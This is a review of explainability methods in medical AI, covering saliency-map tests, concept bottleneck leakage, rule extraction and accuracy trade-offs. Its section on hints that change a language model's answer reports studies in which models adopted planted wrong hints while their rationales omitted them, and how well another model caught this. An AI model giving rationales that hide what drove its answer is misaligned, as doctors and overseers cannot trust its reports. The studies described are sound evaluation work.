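When the deletion test blackens patches, Grad-CAM seems barely better than chance and HiResCAM slightly worse. When it switches the patches off instead, both are clearly better than chance, although the maps and the network are the same. A poor deletion result may therefore be due to the test rather than the map. The network diagnosed only 57 percent of the 116 test samples correctly, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better models, but the problem with black patches probably applies to them too.

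Pathologists often see a different kind of heat map, which shows attention weights. Networks that read whole slides cut each slide into many small patches and give every patch a weight. According to *GCE-MIL* (2026), existing methods based on these weights fail all its criteria, including whether the highlighted patches are enough to produce the answer and whether the answer depends on them. *GCE-MIL* proposes a replacement, so its evaluation of existing methods is not independent. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends running randomisation, insertion and deletion tests on Grad-CAM maps and checking that the maps are stable across hospitals.

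### Maps that miss the disease

If a heat map misses a tumour, either the map wrongly shows what the model used or the model based its answer on something else. Many studies score maps by their overlap with a radiologist's outline, but that score cannot distinguish these two failures.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods. Every method failed at least one of their criteria, and all located abnormalities less well than networks trained to locate them. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) describes similar tests on chest X-rays with pneumonia. These tests measured the maps' overlap with boxes drawn around the disease, the effect of randomising weights and labels, and whether separately trained networks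 produced the same maps.

Of these tests, only randomisation directly checks whether a map is faithful to the network. A faithful map will miss the pneumonia if the network relied on a side marker, and two networks may produce different maps because they rely on different regions. But Arun and colleagues are right either way that a hospital that wants software to show where an abnormality is should use a network trained to locate it.

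Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, examined the two failures separately. Jaheen trained three kinds of network to distinguish malignant from benign lesions on digitised film mammograms, then made saliency maps for 1,345 images with cancer. Dense breast tissue can hide cancers because it looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 58 percent of images of non-dense breasts and 44 percent of those of dense breasts.

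Yet the maps did reflect the networks to some extent. In 94 to 99 percent of images, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the malignancy score more than removing the least highlighted ones. This is a weak test, because a map can pass it without marking everything that mattered, but a map unrelated to the network would pass only about half the time.

Jaheen also tested whether the networks were using the cancers at all. The study used software to replace each lesion with an imitation of the surrounding tissue, then compared the fall in the score with the effect of doing the same to areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so the worse maps were partly due to the networks themselves. The type of lesion also explained much of the difference. Calcifications, clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 59 percent of the lesions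 in dense breasts and 32 percent in the others, and the maps located them less well than solid lumps.

A radiologist who sees a red patch on healthy tissue cannot tell whether the map is faithful without an experiment like Jaheen's. If the map is unfaithful, the score may still be sound and she can ignore the map. If it is faithful, the score depends on something other than the cancer and she should doubt the score. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of prostate cancer slides, therefore measures faithfulness and location separately, and notes that faithfulness alone is typically not enough for clinical practice.

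### Methods that disagree about the same patient

The intensive care staff in the Australian interviews saw two explanations of the same alert with different leading factors. Heat maps also conflict. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compared five ways of explaining networks that look for breast cancer cells in small images of lymph node tissue. The study scored how well the heat maps overlapped with pathologists' outlines on 2,847 images, with 1 as a perfect match. It also ran a deletion test, which replaced the pixels ranked most important with the image's average colour and recorded the average fall in the estimated probability of cancer. A larger fall suggests a more faithful map.

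| Method | Overlap with pathologists | Average fall in probability | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME with square patches | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The overlap figures are for the most accurate of three networks, and the falls in probability are averages over all three. SHAP ranked first on faithfulness but third on overlap, so a hospital that let pathologists pick the most convincing maps would probably not get the most faithful ones. The deletion figures need some caution, because filling in pixels with the average colour can make an image as unlike the network's training images as black patches would.

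Costa da Silva also reports that the maps of more accurate networks overlapped better with the outlines (a correlation of 0.81), and takes this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of cancer. The correlation covers 15 combinations of method and network but only three networks, too few to establish such a pattern.

Agreement between methods ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. If two maps mark areas of equal size, an agreement of 0.52 means that nearly half of each marked area lies outside the other. The methods define importance differently, so this does not prove that either map is wrong. Suppose a sepsis model starts at a risk of 10 percent, adds 30 percentage points if the heart rate, the breathing rate or both are high, and adds 10 if the white cell count is high. It gives a patient with all three findings a risk of 50 percent.

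| Finding | Fall in risk if only this finding were normal | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| High heart rate | 0 | 15 |
| High breathing rate | 0 | 15 |
| High white cell count | 10 | 10 |

The white cell count ranks first in importance by one measure and last by the other, yet both columns are correct about the model. Returning the heart rate to normal doesn't change the score because the breathing rate still adds the 30 points, while SHAP divides those points between the two findings. A nurse can use the first column to see what would lower the score and the second to see which findings contributed to it. If an alert lists "top reasons" without stating how it ranks them, she can't tell which measure it uses.

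Costa da Silva suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of three methods mark, arguing that agreement between such different methods is unlikely to be an artefact. The planted-tag experiment gives good reason to doubt this, because all four methods highlighted a tag that the network ignored, so a vote among them would have confirmed the mistake. A deletion test may not settle a disagreement between methods either. Poolpol and colleagues found that, on scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout scored about equally well although their maps looked noticeably different.

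*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against choosing whichever map fits their own impression, because that would only confirm what they already believed. If one method highlights a lung mass and another highlights the edge of the image, the paper advises them to consult the validation data, report the conflict to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and make their own judgment without relying on either map.

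### Hints that change a language model's answer

Researchers test whether a language model's written rationale includes what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that a particular wrong answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was probably responsible, so the researchers check whether the rationale mentions it. A rationale that gives only medical reasons has left out something that helped decide the answer.

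In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran this kind of test on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They published the results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The rate at which the models mentioned the hint was often below 20 percent, according to *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026).

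*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 medical exam questions. When given a wrong hint, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent. Their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of the cases, and the other two almost never did. The team searched for acknowledgements with software that matches set phrases, so the search may have missed some subtle ones.

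The hint was an explicit statement that a certain option was correct, and companies train these models to cooperate with users, so it is not surprising that the model followed it. The more serious problem is that someone reading the rationale would not know the model had followed the hint.

### Removing the evidence a rationale cites

Afolabi and colleagues also had the models write up to five reasoning steps for each question and include an exact quotation from the question with every step. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed in only about 10 percent of cases. They took this as a sign that many of the stated reasons played no part in the answer.

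That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. A model that used all three clues could still reach the diagnosis after one was removed, just as the sepsis model's score stayed the same when only the heart rate returned to normal. Removing several clues at once would be a better test, as the team acknowledges.

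They also report that removing passages helped more often than it hurt. However, they calculated the improvement rate only from questions a model had first got wrong, and ChatGPT had got only eight wrong. Across all the edited questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

There is little other medical evidence of this kind. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that the experiment was small and used only multiple-choice questions. The review found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal calculations.

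### The reasoning and the answer a doctor sees

A reasoning model produces a long trace of intermediate steps and then a shorter answer, and doctors usually read only the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested both the trace and the answer, using 8,627 medical questions and three models. Full traces are available for R1-14B and OSS-120B but not for GPT-5.4. They added a sentence that either made a false medical claim supporting a wrong option or simply asserted that the option was correct. They checked 1,153 of the questions to see whether the models mentioned the added sentence.

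| Model | Chose the wrong option after a false claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Answer omitted the false claim | Answer omitted the bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| OSS-120B | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the false claim did, and every model mentioned it less often. The two models with visible traces mentioned the added sentence much more often in those traces, leaving it out of only 2 to 19 percent of them.

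This looks far better than Anthropic's result, but Linzmayer and Elhadad counted any mention of the sentence, even in traces where the model went on to reject it. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a stricter standard, requiring the reasoning to show that the model relied on the hint to reach its answer.

In a hospital, the misleading sentence might be an old diagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note without checking. Suppose a patient's record lists asthma, but the real cause of her breathlessness is heart failure. A language model given the record answers that she has asthma and cites her wheeze and night-time cough, which fit both conditions. If the answer doesn't mention the old diagnosis, the doctor may mistake it for an independent second opinion. The omission doesn't show that the model ignored the diagnosis. When the misleading sentence was a bare assertion, 61 to 88 percent of the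 answers that didn't mention it had still adopted it.

Access to the trace makes such errors easier to catch. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another language model look for signs that something other than the medical evidence had influenced the decision. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of unaffected cases, it caught 46 percent of misled decisions from OSS-120B's traces, but at most 18 percent from any model's answers. Instructions on what to look for raised these figures to 78 and 32 percent, but the researchers had developed the instructions on the same data, so performance on new cases would probably be lower. Companies withhold the full traces of their most advanced models, so hospitals have only the less informative text to check.

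A trace that omits the hint may still contain the steps that led to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how the hint might act as a subtle bias that builds up over many steps. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this idea on 40 traces in which R1-14B had chosen the wrong option without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the question without the added sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times.

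The partial traces often reproduced the error. After a false claim, about a third of the trace was typically enough for the model to choose the wrong option half the time. After a bare assertion, it took nearly three-quarters of the trace, and by then the model may simply have been about to state its answer. At least for false claims, the written steps seem to have helped produce the answer, so the trace was incomplete rather than invented. A developer could use such a trace to find where the reasoning went wrong, but the doctor with the breathless patient would still not learn that the asthma diagnosis came from the old notes.

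## Whether hybrid models reason with the concepts they name

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which gave these models their name, gives the example of a network that estimates findings such as bone spurs and uses them to grade arthritis. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed that the accuracy of the grade depends heavily on those estimates. They used 36,369 knee X-rays, each with expert values for ten findings that doctors use to grade arthritis. When the final step computed the grade from the experts' values, its typical error was 0.16. With the network's estimates, the error rose to 0.44, so most of it came from reading the X-ray rather than from computing the grade.

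A radiologist who checks the model's findings can notice a wrong one. Concept leakage and reasoning shortcuts are harder to notice because the diagnosis can still be accurate. Leakage means that a finding's score carries information beyond the finding it is named after, while a shortcut means that the score represents something else entirely.

### Concept leakage

If a score measures only bone spurs, an arthritis grade computed from it should be no more accurate than one computed from an expert's assessment of bone spurs. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this with models that each used a single finding. They trained the two stages together, in turn (the second stage learning from the network's estimates), or separately (the second stage learning from the experts' values). The table gives the typical error in the grade.

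| Where the findings come from | One finding, range over the ten | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Network, stages trained together | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Network, stages trained in turn | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Network, stages trained separately | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |

With joint training, the model's score for one finding predicted arthritis severity almost as well as its scores for ten, and far better than the expert's value for that finding did. The score was still labelled as the finding but had become an estimate of severity. Results from the other two training methods stayed close to the experts' figures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that only separate training might make the concepts work as intended.

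A model can use information beyond its named concepts even when it learns to predict the concepts first and the answer afterwards, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and could not help separate odd digits from even ones. The model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

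The extra information was in the exact values of the scores. If a network gives one image 0.03 for "is a 4" and another 0.001, the scores reflect how much each image resembles a 4, and the second stage had learned which resemblances go with odd digits. Similarly, a score of 0.1 or 0.2 for bone spurs in a knee that has none might reflect the patient's age.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated conditions held. A jointly trained model with scores for only two of the conditions reached an AUC of 0.999, although the true values of those two allow at most 0.875. The two scores must also have contained information about the third condition. Each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with the 0.5 expected from a score without leakage.

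*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model scores a biopsy on a list of findings, such as tumour grade, and uses the scores to recommend cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so the model may learn to store signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. If a pathologist then corrects the grade, the correction also erases the information about spread, and the recommendation may change for that reason alone.

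### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini and colleagues define leakage with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated. A model leaks if either of these is true:

I(score; diagnosis) > I(true finding; diagnosis)

I(score for finding 1; finding 2) > I(true finding 1; finding 2)

In the first case, the score contains more information about the diagnosis than the finding itself does. In the second, the score for one finding contains too much information about another. Measures based on these comparisons were better than earlier measures at predicting how well models responded to corrected concepts. They are useful to a developer choosing between models, but they give only the amount of leakage, so they would not show the pathologist that the tumour grade contained signs of spread.

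Several remedies have worked less well than their designers hoped. One gives the network an extra, unlabelled score for whatever the list leaves out. Mahinpei and colleagues found that this score did not reliably pick up the missing condition, and that the named scores stayed impure. Another, concept whitening, forces the scores to be uncorrelated, which isn't enough because uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related. For example, a number and its square are uncorrelated over the range from −1 to 1, although the number determines its square.

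Rounding each concept score to yes or no removes the information in its exact value. According to Parisini and colleagues, a model with yes-or-no concepts and separately trained stages cannot leak information, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious, because they found that even a modest number of yes-or-no answers to meaningless questions can reveal a good deal about an image. Ten such answers have 1,024 possible combinations. The disagreement is partly about the definition of leakage, since Parisini and colleagues count only information beyond what the true answers contain.

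Newer designs differ in how much information they let the network's representation of each concept hold. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that predicts each representation from its concept alone, which should discourage the network from storing anything else there. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a list of numbers. They are often as accurate as black-box models, but Parisini and colleagues found that their performance came mainly from the extra information in those lists.

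Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice, and on bird photographs the models that limited leakage lost more accuracy as the list got shorter. He calls leakage benign if the model still gives accurate answers once someone has supplied the correct concepts, and he proposes training models to meet that condition. The test is sensible and would catch the worst cases.

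He also argues that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong. If a model computes its answer only from the findings on the screen, those findings explain the answer, however poor it is. A doctor who knows that such a model ignores the spread of a cancer can allow for the spread herself, but not if leakage has already put an unknown amount of information about it into the tumour grade. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections unreliable when the data change, and moving a model to a new hospital changes the data.

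### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato, Teso and colleagues analysed reasoning shortcuts in *Not all neuro-symbolic concepts are created equal* (2023). The pleural effusion rule is enough to show how these shortcuts arise. For simplicity, assume that a patient has an effusion if and only if the heart is enlarged and the diaphragm is obscured, and that the training X-rays are labelled for effusion but not for the two findings.

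A network that swapped the two findings would score "enlarged heart" as 1 when the diaphragm is obscured and "obscured diaphragm" as 1 when the heart is enlarged.

| Heart really enlarged | Diaphragm really obscured | Screen: "enlarged heart" | Screen: "obscured diaphragm" | Effusion according to the rule | Effusion in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
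| No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| No | No | No | No | No | No |

The last two columns are identical because "A and B" means the same as "B and A". Training therefore doesn't penalize the swap, and no test of the diagnosis can reveal it. That includes external validation at other hospitals, the best safeguard against data shortcuts.

The swap does harm when a doctor uses the findings. The patient in the second row has an enlarged heart and a clear diaphragm. The radiologist sees that the displayed score for an enlarged heart is wrong and correctly changes it to "yes". Both scores are now "yes", so the software replaces its correct diagnosis with an effusion that the patient doesn't have.

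The swap is one of many ways to assign the scores that always give the right diagnosis. When both findings are present, both scores must be "yes". For each of the other three combinations of findings, any pair of scores works except two "yes" scores, which leaves three choices. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments, only one of which matches the names. In another, both scores copy the diagnosis, so the network detects effusion directly, as a black box would, and the rule adds nothing.

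### What removes the ambiguity, and what it costs

More information in training rules out some of the 27 assignments.

| What training includes besides effusion labels | Assignments that still fit | Does the swap still fit? | Extra work for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | Yes | None |
| A second outcome that occurs when either finding is present | 4 | Yes | Writing and checking a rule |
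| A second outcome that occurs when the heart is enlarged and the diaphragm is clear | 4 | No | Writing and checking a rule |
| Labels for "enlarged heart" | 4 | No | One judgement per X-ray |
| Labels for both findings | 1 | No | Two judgements per X-ray |

Adding another rule helps stop the network from swapping the two findings only if the rule treats them differently. The rule also has to be correct, because a wrong one would push the network towards wrong concepts. Each X-ray also needs a label for the new rule's outcome.

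Training the network on several tasks can require less work from radiologists. If the network also has to predict heart size as measured by an ultrasound scan, that measurement defines "enlarged heart" without their help. But only some patients have had the scan, mostly those whose doctors already suspected heart disease.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy and the most laborious. Yang and colleagues used 2,253 Fitzpatrick17k skin images for training, and labelling each one for 32 concepts requires 72,096 judgements. At five seconds per judgement, this would take a dermatologist about 100 hours, compared with about three hours for one diagnosis per image. Detecting a complete swap takes far less work, because a few X-rays on which the two findings differ would reveal it.

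Even full labels don't guarantee that a network uses the right part of the image. The count of 27 assumes that the network receives only the two findings, but a real network receives the whole X-ray and could still learn to recognise portable machines instead of obscured diaphragms. Margeloiu and colleagues found that heat maps for the concept "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, whether the stages were trained together or separately. They partly blamed the heat maps, which are unreliable enough that this result is only weak evidence that the network used the wrong part of the image.

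Developers can also restrict which part of an image the network receives. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe SimpleMind, a system that checks the position of breathing tubes on chest X-rays. It uses explicit knowledge of how the parts of the chest relate to calculate the area a network should search. A network that receives only the area around the diaphragm cannot report the size of the heart by mistake, although it could still confuse fluid with a skin fold.

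### Extracted rules that misdescribe the network

If Doctor XAI's best fidelity of 0.89 is a share of cases, its rules disagreed with the network in about one case in nine. An average also doesn't show which patients the disagreements affect. If ten patients in 100 have a rare disease and the rules disagree with the network on all ten, fidelity can still be 0.90.

Adding rules would improve the match only up to a point. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic methods for explaining deep learning, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) write that compact sets of rules miss unusual cases and larger sets become unreadable. Developers may also have to extract the rules again when the patient population changes.

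Medical knowledge can make extracted rules more convincing without making them more faithful. TREPAN Reloaded, another method that Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe, turns a network into a decision tree and favours conditions that make clinical sense. They count it as an advantage that the trees contain fewer spurious patterns, but this is true only if the network doesn't use those patterns. If the network relies on a metal marker in the corner of the X-ray, a method that favours clinically sensible conditions may replace the marker with a finding that often accompanies it, and an auditor who reads the tree will miss the fault.

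### Misread facts

Having a language model extract the facts from a record twice catches some misreadings, but Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, extra readings cannot remove errors that all readings share.

In a test on legal contracts, a language model also checked each extracted fact against the source. With DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers remained after the comparison of two readings. The check withheld 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. With Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. The checker can make the same mistakes as the model that extracted the facts, so a hospital would still need people to compare a sample of the facts with the records.

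### Patients with several diseases

Rules can also fail when every fact is right, and this is more likely in patients with several diseases. For example, a man may have both atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots, and a bleeding stomach ulcer. One rule recommends a blood thinner for his heart, and another forbids it because of the ulcer. A program that applies both strictly reaches a contradiction, so someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. A program that weights its rules may produce a score near 0.5, which looks like uncertainty about the facts even though the score is due to the conflict between the rules.

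Experts cannot write an exception for every combination of diseases, since fifty diseases form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Training alone does not resolve the conflict either. Stan and colleagues warn that rules built into training can contradict one another, and that enforcing an incomplete rule more strictly can make the model less accurate.

One disease or its treatment can also hide the findings that a rule for another disease requires. A rule that diagnoses pneumonia from a cough and a fever will miss it in a patient whose steroids suppress the fever. A rule may also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In a patient with both heart failure and lung cancer, the heart failure enlarges the heart, but the cancer may cause the effusion. A rule that infers an effusion from an enlarged heart would be correct, but a doctor who accepts "enlarged heart" as the explanation might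 not look for the cancer.

### Named steps and separate tests

Hybrid models at least make these errors at a named step. When a black box misses an effusion, nobody can tell whether it misread the diaphragm or gave it too little weight. A hybrid shows the finding and the rule separately. This helps even with the swapped network, because a radiologist who looks at the patient in the second row will see that both findings are wrong. But she has to check the findings to notice the error, and she would notice nothing wrong in patients who have both findings or neither.

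Separating the steps also makes the reasoning more reliable. On 240 legal questions that each required two to four steps, Li and colleagues raised accuracy from 84.6 to 98.8 percent by having a language model extract the facts and a logic program draw the conclusion. Reviewers of such a system mainly need to check whether the extracted facts are right.

The other reply is that developers can test concepts one at a time, unlike the units of an ordinary network. But overall concept accuracy, the usual summary figure, is a poor test. A typical Fitzpatrick17k image lacks about 29 of the 32 concepts, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 91 percent of the time. The bottleneck model whose stages Yang and colleagues trained one after another scored 91.6 percent. On Derm7pt, always answering "absent" would score 75 percent, and the two bottleneck models scored 75.0 and 78.8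 percent.

LogicCBM, which combines concepts with learned logical rules, did worse than the empty strategy on both datasets. One version diagnosed 88.5 percent of the Fitzpatrick17k images correctly but got only 71.8 percent of the concepts right. Yang and colleagues did not investigate why, but leakage or a reasoning shortcut would produce this pattern.

A better test would report sensitivity and specificity for each concept. Estimating a concept's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points requires roughly 100 images that show the concept. If only 2 percent of images do, experts have to review about 5,000 to find that many. Since an accurate concept can still leak, developers should also replace the network's findings with the experts' and see whether the diagnoses improve, as Yang and colleagues did.

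Developers do not test these things consistently. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025, of which 123 described hybrid models, 79 extracted rules from networks and 71 built symbolic knowledge into training. They report that evaluation methods vary and that studies with human participants are scarce. Their first recommendation is that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy. None of the results they list for their four healthcare examples comes from a test with clinicians. The review covers mainly leading AI journals and conferences, so it may have missed user studies in medical journals.

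Stan and colleagues also warn that "concept alignment is often the bottleneck", meaning that a network's internal representations are hard to match to the concepts experts use. The successful systems they reviewed typically used a small set of concepts relevant to the task and treated mismatches as warnings to investigate. A short list takes less work to label and is quicker for a doctor to check, but it leaves out more of what matters for the diagnosis, which encourages leakage.

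## What accuracy readable and hybrid models give up

A model that reasons only from a short list of findings may be less accurate than one that can use everything in the data. The size of the loss depends mainly on the kind of data. It is usually small for tables of laboratory values and vital signs, harder to measure for images, and probably large for open-ended diagnosis from free text.

### Laboratory values and vital signs

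Rudin's claim that simple models suffice was mainly about this kind of data, and most of the evidence supports it. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. They measured differences in the logit of the AUC, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale.

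In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in logit AUC between logistic regression and machine learning was zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18). If a regression model has an AUC of 0.75, that interval corresponds to a machine learning AUC between 0.71 and 0.78, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning scored 0.34 higher, enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. Its apparent advantage therefore came from the weaker studies. But half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and flexible models often need more data than that to reach their full accuracy.

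Additive models, which give each variable a curve, can do better than plain regression. Caruana and colleagues compared AUCs on their two hospital tasks:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs of variables | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

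Caruana's team had developed the additive model, so an outside check is useful. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets, not all of them medical. They tuned the settings of every method and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But black boxes are improving too. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented a network pre-trained on millions of artificial tables. It beat earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, a common size in medicine.

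Plain regression can still be much less accurate than a black box. *MedXAI* (Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) graded diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from four types of lesion detected in eye photographs. Logistic regression got 77.3 percent of the grades right, and gradient boosting, a black box made of many small decision trees, got 84.7 percent. Doctors define some grades by thresholds, such as a number of haemorrhages, and a single weight per lesion type represents a threshold poorly. An additive model might have recovered part of the 7.4-point gap, but the study did not test one.

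### Images

For skin images, the accuracy lost depends on how strictly the concepts keep their meaning. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the bottleneck models with the more accurate concepts were less accurate than a black box by 2.8 percentage points on one dataset and 11.1 points on the other. Joint training closed the larger gap but made the concepts less accurate, which a comparison of diagnoses alone would not show.

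Prototype networks seem to give up less accuracy. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) built prototype versions of six standard networks for identifying birds. Their accuracy ranged from about three percentage points above the original network's to three and a half below. This result is less impressive than it sounds because most of a prototype network is still a black box.

Some hybrids are more accurate than the networks they are based on. *XAI-MeD* (Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) combined deep networks with classifiers that use medically meaningful features, and an algorithm chose the order in which to consult them. One task was to find where in the brain epileptic seizures begin. Software splits each patient's brain scan into more than 110 patterns of activity, of which only about five come from the seizure zone. The knowledge-based part of the system examines features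 such as the number of active clusters and whether activity crosses the fluid-filled ventricles.

| System | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Patterns left for an expert to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network alone | 46.1% | 48.9% | 10 |
| Earlier knowledge-based system | 75.0% | 79.5% | 43 |
| XAI-MeD | 84.6% | 89.7% | 18 |

The gain over the deep network is very large, but the researchers had trained that network only to separate noise from brain activity, so its failure to find the seizure zone is weak evidence of how well a black box trained for the whole task would do. The gain of about ten points over the earlier knowledge-based system is more informative. XAI-MeD also reached 87.5 percent accuracy at a second hospital without retraining, which is encouraging for a rare target.

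The other task was grading diabetic retinopathy. The researchers trained the system on three public datasets and tested it on a fourth, repeating this so that each dataset was the test set once.

| System | APTOS | EyePACS | Messidor | Messidor-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own deep network | 50.1% | 69.4% | 58.1% | 67.1% | 61.2% |
| Best rival network | 50.0% | 73.6% | 65.2% | 73.3% | 65.5% |
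| Knowledge-based part alone | 60.7% | 68.5% | 58.7% | 67.7% | 63.7% |
| XAI-MeD | 53.1% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 75.6% | 68.0% |

*XAI-MeD* reports a 6 percent gain on unfamiliar data, while *MedXAI* reports 3 percent for the same average. The 6 percent figure appears to come from a comparison with the team's own network, and the 3 percent figure from a comparison with the best competing model. On APTOS, the combined model did much worse than its knowledge-based part alone.

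The results for rare, severe grades need even more caution. The deep network had F1 scores of 45.2 and 51.8 percent on the two most severe grades. *MedXAI* reports that the hybrid raised these to 50.1 and 57.3, relative gains of 10.8 and 10.6 percent. *XAI-MeD* reports the same baseline but hybrid scores of 56.0 and 62.4, which exactly equal the baseline plus 10.8 and 10.6 percentage points. Unless the team reran the experiment and happened to get these figures, the real gain is about five points.

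XAI-MeD is also a weak test of whether readability reduces accuracy. For retinopathy, its knowledge-based classifiers use gradient boosting, so a doctor can see which lesions go in but can't follow the calculation. The lesion detectors were also trained on hand-annotated images, which contain information that a plain network trained only on grades does not get.

Extra information also complicates the comparison in *NeuroSymAD* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its hybrid for Alzheimer's disease starts with a network's score from a brain scan. Rules that a language model drew from medical literature then raise or lower the score for factors such as age, smoking and cognitive performance, by amounts set in training. Adding the rules to four networks raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 points. For the best of them, accuracy rose from 85.7 to 88.6 percent, but average sensitivity fell from 95.3 to 94.4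 percent and AUC from 0.934 to 0.926.

The original networks were given only the scans, so the improvement may come from the patient's history rather than from the rules. A fair comparison would use a black-box model given the same history. Doctors also diagnose Alzheimer's partly from cognitive tests, so including a cognitive score in the input could reveal much of the diagnosis.

### Free text and open-ended diagnosis

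In open-ended diagnosis, a system must come up with the possible diseases itself and decide which facts matter. The most prominent system for this task is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, described in a paper in *Science* on 22 October 2026. It has language models act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and revise their views as results arrive. The main evaluation used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO was given a short summary of each case and had to ask another model for any further findings.

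MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent. The system's work-ups also cost less than the doctors', according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

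The physicians worked alone, although a hospital would normally send such puzzling cases to specialists. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the system's lead over a hospital, but the system still sets a high standard for any readable alternative. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

The log of questions and tests gives a doctor a useful and accurate record of what information the system requested and when, as MYCIN's log did. It does not show why the language model drew its conclusion from that information.

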